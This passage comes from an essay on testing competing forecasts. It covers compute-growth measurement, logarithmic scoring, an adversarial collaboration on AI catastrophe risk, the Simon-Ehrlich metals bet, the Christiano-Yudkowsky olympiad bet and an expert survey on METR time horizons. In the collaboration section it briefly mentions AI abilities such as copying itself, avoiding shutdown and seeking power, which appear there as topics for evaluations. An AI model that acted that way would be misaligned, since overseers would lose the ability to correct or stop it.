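The two forecasters also need to know when the data will distinguish between their forecasts. Estimates of undisclosed training compute are often wrong by about a factor of 2, which we can treat as one standard deviation on a log scale. The ratio between the two forecasts doubles every year, so if we assume for now that the forecasters agree on today's value, their forecasts will differ by one standard deviation after one year and three after three years.

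Analysts could distinguish the two forecasts sooner by comparing them on a quantity that can be measured more accurately. Suppose both forecasters agree that chips in the largest training systems will get 1.7x faster each year, that training runs will last 1.4x longer, and that utilisation will stay the same. They then disagree only about the number of chips, which one expects to grow 2.1x a year and the other 1.05x. If analysts can use purchase records, power use and satellite images to count chips to within about 20%, the same factor of 2 after one year is nearly four times the measurement error on a log scale.

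| What they measure | Gap between forecasts | Gap in typical errors | Chance that the estimate lands nearer the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute after 1 year | 2x | 1 | 31% |
| Training compute after 2 years | 4x | 2 | 16% |
| Training compute after 3 years | 8x | 3 | 7% |
| Number of chips after 1 year | 2x | 3.8 | 3% |

The last column assumes that one of the two growth factors is exactly right and that measurement is the only source of error. Real growth also varies from year to year, so all these percentages are too low. The chip count can settle only the dispute about chips. If training runs stopped getting longer, the 5x forecaster could be right about chips but wrong about training compute, so the two forecasters should also write down the assumptions they share and check those.

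Errors in the starting value also matter. If today's estimate and the estimate made three years from now are each off by a factor of 2, independently, the growth between them is off by a factor of about 2.7. On a log scale, the gap between the forecasts then falls from three times the error to about twice the error. But if an analyst makes the same mistake in both years, such as assuming too high a utilisation, it cancels out of the growth estimate.

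This arithmetic helps to set the review dates. Reviewing the training-compute forecast after one year would mostly produce arguments about measurement, so the pair might review the chip count yearly and the compute estimate after three years. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) is an example of what a scheduled review can contain. Three months after publishing their current model, the AI Futures Project's forecasters reported that one median date for a fully automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and they explained why. One reason was the switch to METR's new task suite, so part of the shift came from a change in measurement. The forecasters tentatively plan to publish an update every quarter.

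### Scoring one answer

Each forecaster can give a probability that the estimate will show at least 3.5x growth after one year, as the criterion above requires. If measurement error were the only source of uncertainty, the 5x forecaster would give about 70% and the 2.5x forecaster about 30%.

The logarithmic rule scores each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Base-2 logarithms give scores in bits. If the answer is yes, the 5x forecaster scores log₂ 0.7, or −0.51, and the 2.5x forecaster scores log₂ 0.3, or −1.74. Scores closer to zero are better, so the 5x forecaster leads by 1.22 bits.

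This is a proper scoring rule, so someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening gets the best expected score, −0.88, by saying 70%. Saying 60% gives an expected score of −0.91, and saying 80% gives −0.92. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong scores minus infinity.

A lead of 1.22 bits means that the 5x forecaster gave the actual answer 2.3 times the probability that the 2.5x forecaster did (0.7/0.3). An observer who trusted both equally beforehand should now put 70% on the 5x forecaster and 30% on the other. One who began with 80% on the 2.5x forecaster should lower that to 63%. Even if the 5x forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, the 2.5x forecaster will win this question 30% of the time.

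With nine independent questions like this one, the better forecaster can expect a lead of about 4.4 bits, or odds of 21 to 1, but would still have a 10% chance of being behind. But nine questions about the same few models aren't independent, because one delayed data centre could affect them all. Questions about chip sales, electricity use and prices would add more evidence.

Each result is more informative if the forecasters record full distributions. Measured growth of 3.6x and of 10x both count as yes, and both give the 5x forecaster the same 1.22 bits. But 3.6x lies almost midway between the two forecasts on a log scale, so it hardly favours either. If each forecast is scored by the probability density it gave to the measured value, 3.6x is nearly a draw, while 10x is 4.5 times as likely under the faster forecast.

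### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

Some researchers have tried to bring opponents together in this way. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, defines an adversarial collaboration as one in which scientists who disagree jointly design decisive tests. The best-documented attempt in AI forecasting is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked why careful people differ so much about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery.

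They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were specialists. All the concerned participants were specialists. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

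| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small movement wasn't all due to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The study had no third group that went the eight weeks without discussion, so it is hard to say how much the collaboration contributed.

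Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. The two sides also largely agreed about AI's progress in the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair, one person from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. In the invented example above, the answer about spending would remove at least a third of the gap.

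Individual forecasts could move more than the gap between the groups did. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. In the report's example, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. The forecast falls to 6.2% if it does and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. But the two groups mostly had different cruxes, so evidence that changed one group's forecasts might not change the other's. The concerned would respond to results from research on controlling AI, while the sceptics would respond to lethal technologies or an AI seeking power in practice.

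AI's near-term effect on the economy and progress in many of its capabilities were popular subjects but weak cruxes. A strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, which is useful to know but hard to investigate directly.

The project failed to produce agreement, but it located the disagreement fairly well. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct. This resembles the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over which history to extend. The groups were much closer on longer-term forecasts, with median probabilities of 30% and 40% for a set of very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years.

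A dispute about training compute should be easier to settle, since new data arrive every few months and nobody has to wait until 2100 for the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so less extreme opponents might converge more. Still, the result is a reason not to plan a debate on the assumption that enough hours of good discussion will close the gap.

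### The bet on five metals

A bet pays one side on a set date whether or not anyone has changed their mind. The most famous bet between two forecasters of a trend began in 1980. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected a growing population to make raw materials scarcer, and the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to make them cheaper. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They tracked $1,000 worth of the metals, $200 of each. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher after ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would.

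The price of the basket fell by 36%, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque. Many people have since cited the result as proof that resources are not running out.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested how much the bet's outcome depended on the decade. They reran the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average return of 12.8%. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. He would have won 59.5% of 25-year periods.

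Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, answered with data up to 2019. They found that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time when war years were left out. The exclusion is defensible because wars raise metal prices for reasons that have little to do with population. But nobody making a ten-year bet can exclude a future war, and removing years after seeing the prices invites the same suspicion as removing an inconvenient outlier.

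Both percentages rest on less evidence than they seem to, because the 99 periods overlap and 109 years of prices contain only ten separate decades. If each decade were a coin toss, a given side would win at least six of the ten about 38% of the time. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier count by decades, in which Simon won five out of ten by large margins.

The end date matters as much as the decade. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner finds that Simon would have led for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start. Kirchner also notes that the winner depends on which commodities are in the basket. A much larger basket would have followed the general price trend more closely and left less to luck, though Ehrlich would still have lost in the 1980s.

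The larger problem is that metal prices are a poor measure of what the two men disagreed about, because they also respond to recessions, cartels and speculation. Ehrlich accepted the metals although he thought renewable resources were a better indicator of the state of the planet. When Simon wanted a second bet, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered him 15 trends, including global temperature, cropland per person and fish catches. Simon refused. He said it was as if he had offered to bet that athletes would perform better at the next Olympics, and they had proposed a bet on the weather or the condition of the track instead.

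Simon would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends. But some of those trends needn't make people worse off, since less cropland per person can be a sign of better harvests. Simon and Ehrlich had never agreed on which quantity to measure, and settling a bet on metal prices didn't resolve that disagreement.

### The olympiad bet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had much closer opinions to test. They had argued about whether AI progress would be gradual, and in November 2021 they found one concrete question on which their probabilities differed. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano posted in early 2022, gives his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which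 Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

They bet reputation instead of money, and Christiano scored the bet with the logarithmic rule. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both had expected that result.

Christiano also wrote down that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Since today's forecast should equal the probability-weighted average of the possible later ones, four years without a gold should have lowered his probability only to about 24%. Few bettors state their updates in advance, though doing so makes it harder to explain away the result.

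In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI tested its model under the same conditions as human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

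An observer who had trusted both men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, on this evidence alone. Christiano thought even that update might be too strong, as neither had considered the question very carefully. Both were surprised by the result, since they had thought a gold unlikely. A commenter who gave a 30% chance at the time beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

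The test was also noisier than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. In an ordinary year, which has two hard problems, the same models might have missed gold. Epoch AI does credit the models with reliability, because they got five long proofs right with one submission each.

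Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano of an AI built before the olympiad. This disputed deadline could have mattered, but the medals came within days of the contest. Christiano wrote that he would have given 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December. A trader in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* also complained that the market leaned towards yes, because it required only one of the two men to acknowledge a success. The trader worried about a model that had seen the published solutions in training. A rival question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, avoided most of these difficulties by naming the 2025 problems and requiring a report within a month.

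### The case against betting, and the reply

Christiano himself said that the bet tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it was a weak test of extending trends because there was hardly any trend to extend. Other questions were more relevant to his argument with Yudkowsky, but the two men couldn't find one on which they clearly disagreed. Critics of betting see this as part of a pattern in which the questions people can settle are seldom the ones they care about.

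Betting money adds further problems. A person may refuse a bet out of caution or lack of funds while fully believing the forecast, and a rich person may accept a bad bet for publicity. Traders in the olympiad market disliked tying up their funds for years, which can keep better-informed people from correcting a price. Bets on some outcomes can't be paid out at all. Yudkowsky thought that Christiano's view made a period of very fast economic growth before any catastrophe more likely than his own did. Christiano offered to bet on it, but recognised that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

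Losing a bet may not change anyone's mind either. The bettor in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* had a named adjudicator, but still asked how to turn a win into people updating their views. Forty years after Simon and Ehrlich made their bet, supporters of each were still recalculating the odds.

Most of these objections are to staking money, and two people can publish odds without doing that. Christiano's bits work equally well for a forecaster who is cautious, has no money or is rich. He answered the complaint that one bet proves little by saying he would have liked a larger portfolio of bets. He also doubted that any single result would refute a whole worldview, and expected each to undermine it modestly.

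Negotiating a bet can be useful even if no bet is made. In the chip debate, when the two sides tried to name terms, it turned out that the supposed optimist was the more pessimistic of the two. In 2004 the climate scientist James Annan approached Richard Lindzen, who had reportedly been willing to bet that the world would be cooler in 20 years. They exchanged proposals but never agreed on terms. Such exchanges show readers roughly what odds each side would accept, which public arguments usually don't.

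The objection about narrow questions is the hardest to answer. More bets help only if they cover different parts of the dispute, and writing questions that do this takes far more work than choosing one that is easy to settle.

### Expert panels

A panel can answer many questions at once, without waiting for two opponents to agree on terms. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public through its LEAP panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' predictions of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours.

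On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The next table compares this result with the panel's medians and with three projections, which start from 1.5 hours on 20 April and use the three doubling times METR had fitted in January.

| | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Public, median for the end of 2026 | 3 hours |
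| Experts, median | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours |
| METR's trend since 2019, extended to the end of 2026 | 3.7 hours |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 11 hours |
| Measured by 8 May | 3.1 hours |

The comparison is rough because METR fitted those trends to 50% horizons, but the panel's medians are close to the slowest of the three. Within three weeks, the record had risen most of the way to the level the experts expected by December. The question is about the longest horizon of the year, so the answer can't fall below 3.1 hours unless METR revises its result. The forecasts were probably too low, though one jump between two models is weak evidence about a panel's general skill.

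The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. They expected the 80% horizon to grow 2.3-fold in about eight months, from 1.5 hours to 3.4. Reaching 8 hours needs only another 2.4-fold increase, yet their median date for it was 2030. Superforecasters said 2028. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, or may simply have answered a question about dates more cautiously than one about hours. Opponents restating each other's views would have noticed this tension and asked about it, which a survey does not do.

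Surveys are also sensitive to wording. An earlier LEAP question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge events, rather than to predict the events themselves. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

The 2026 survey used that device for artificial general intelligence, for which no measurement exists. It asked experts for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median answer was 80%. The question included a careful definition, but the panel's own opinion will decide the outcome. Two experts who expect identical machines can therefore give different probabilities because they disagree about how easily their colleagues will be convinced.
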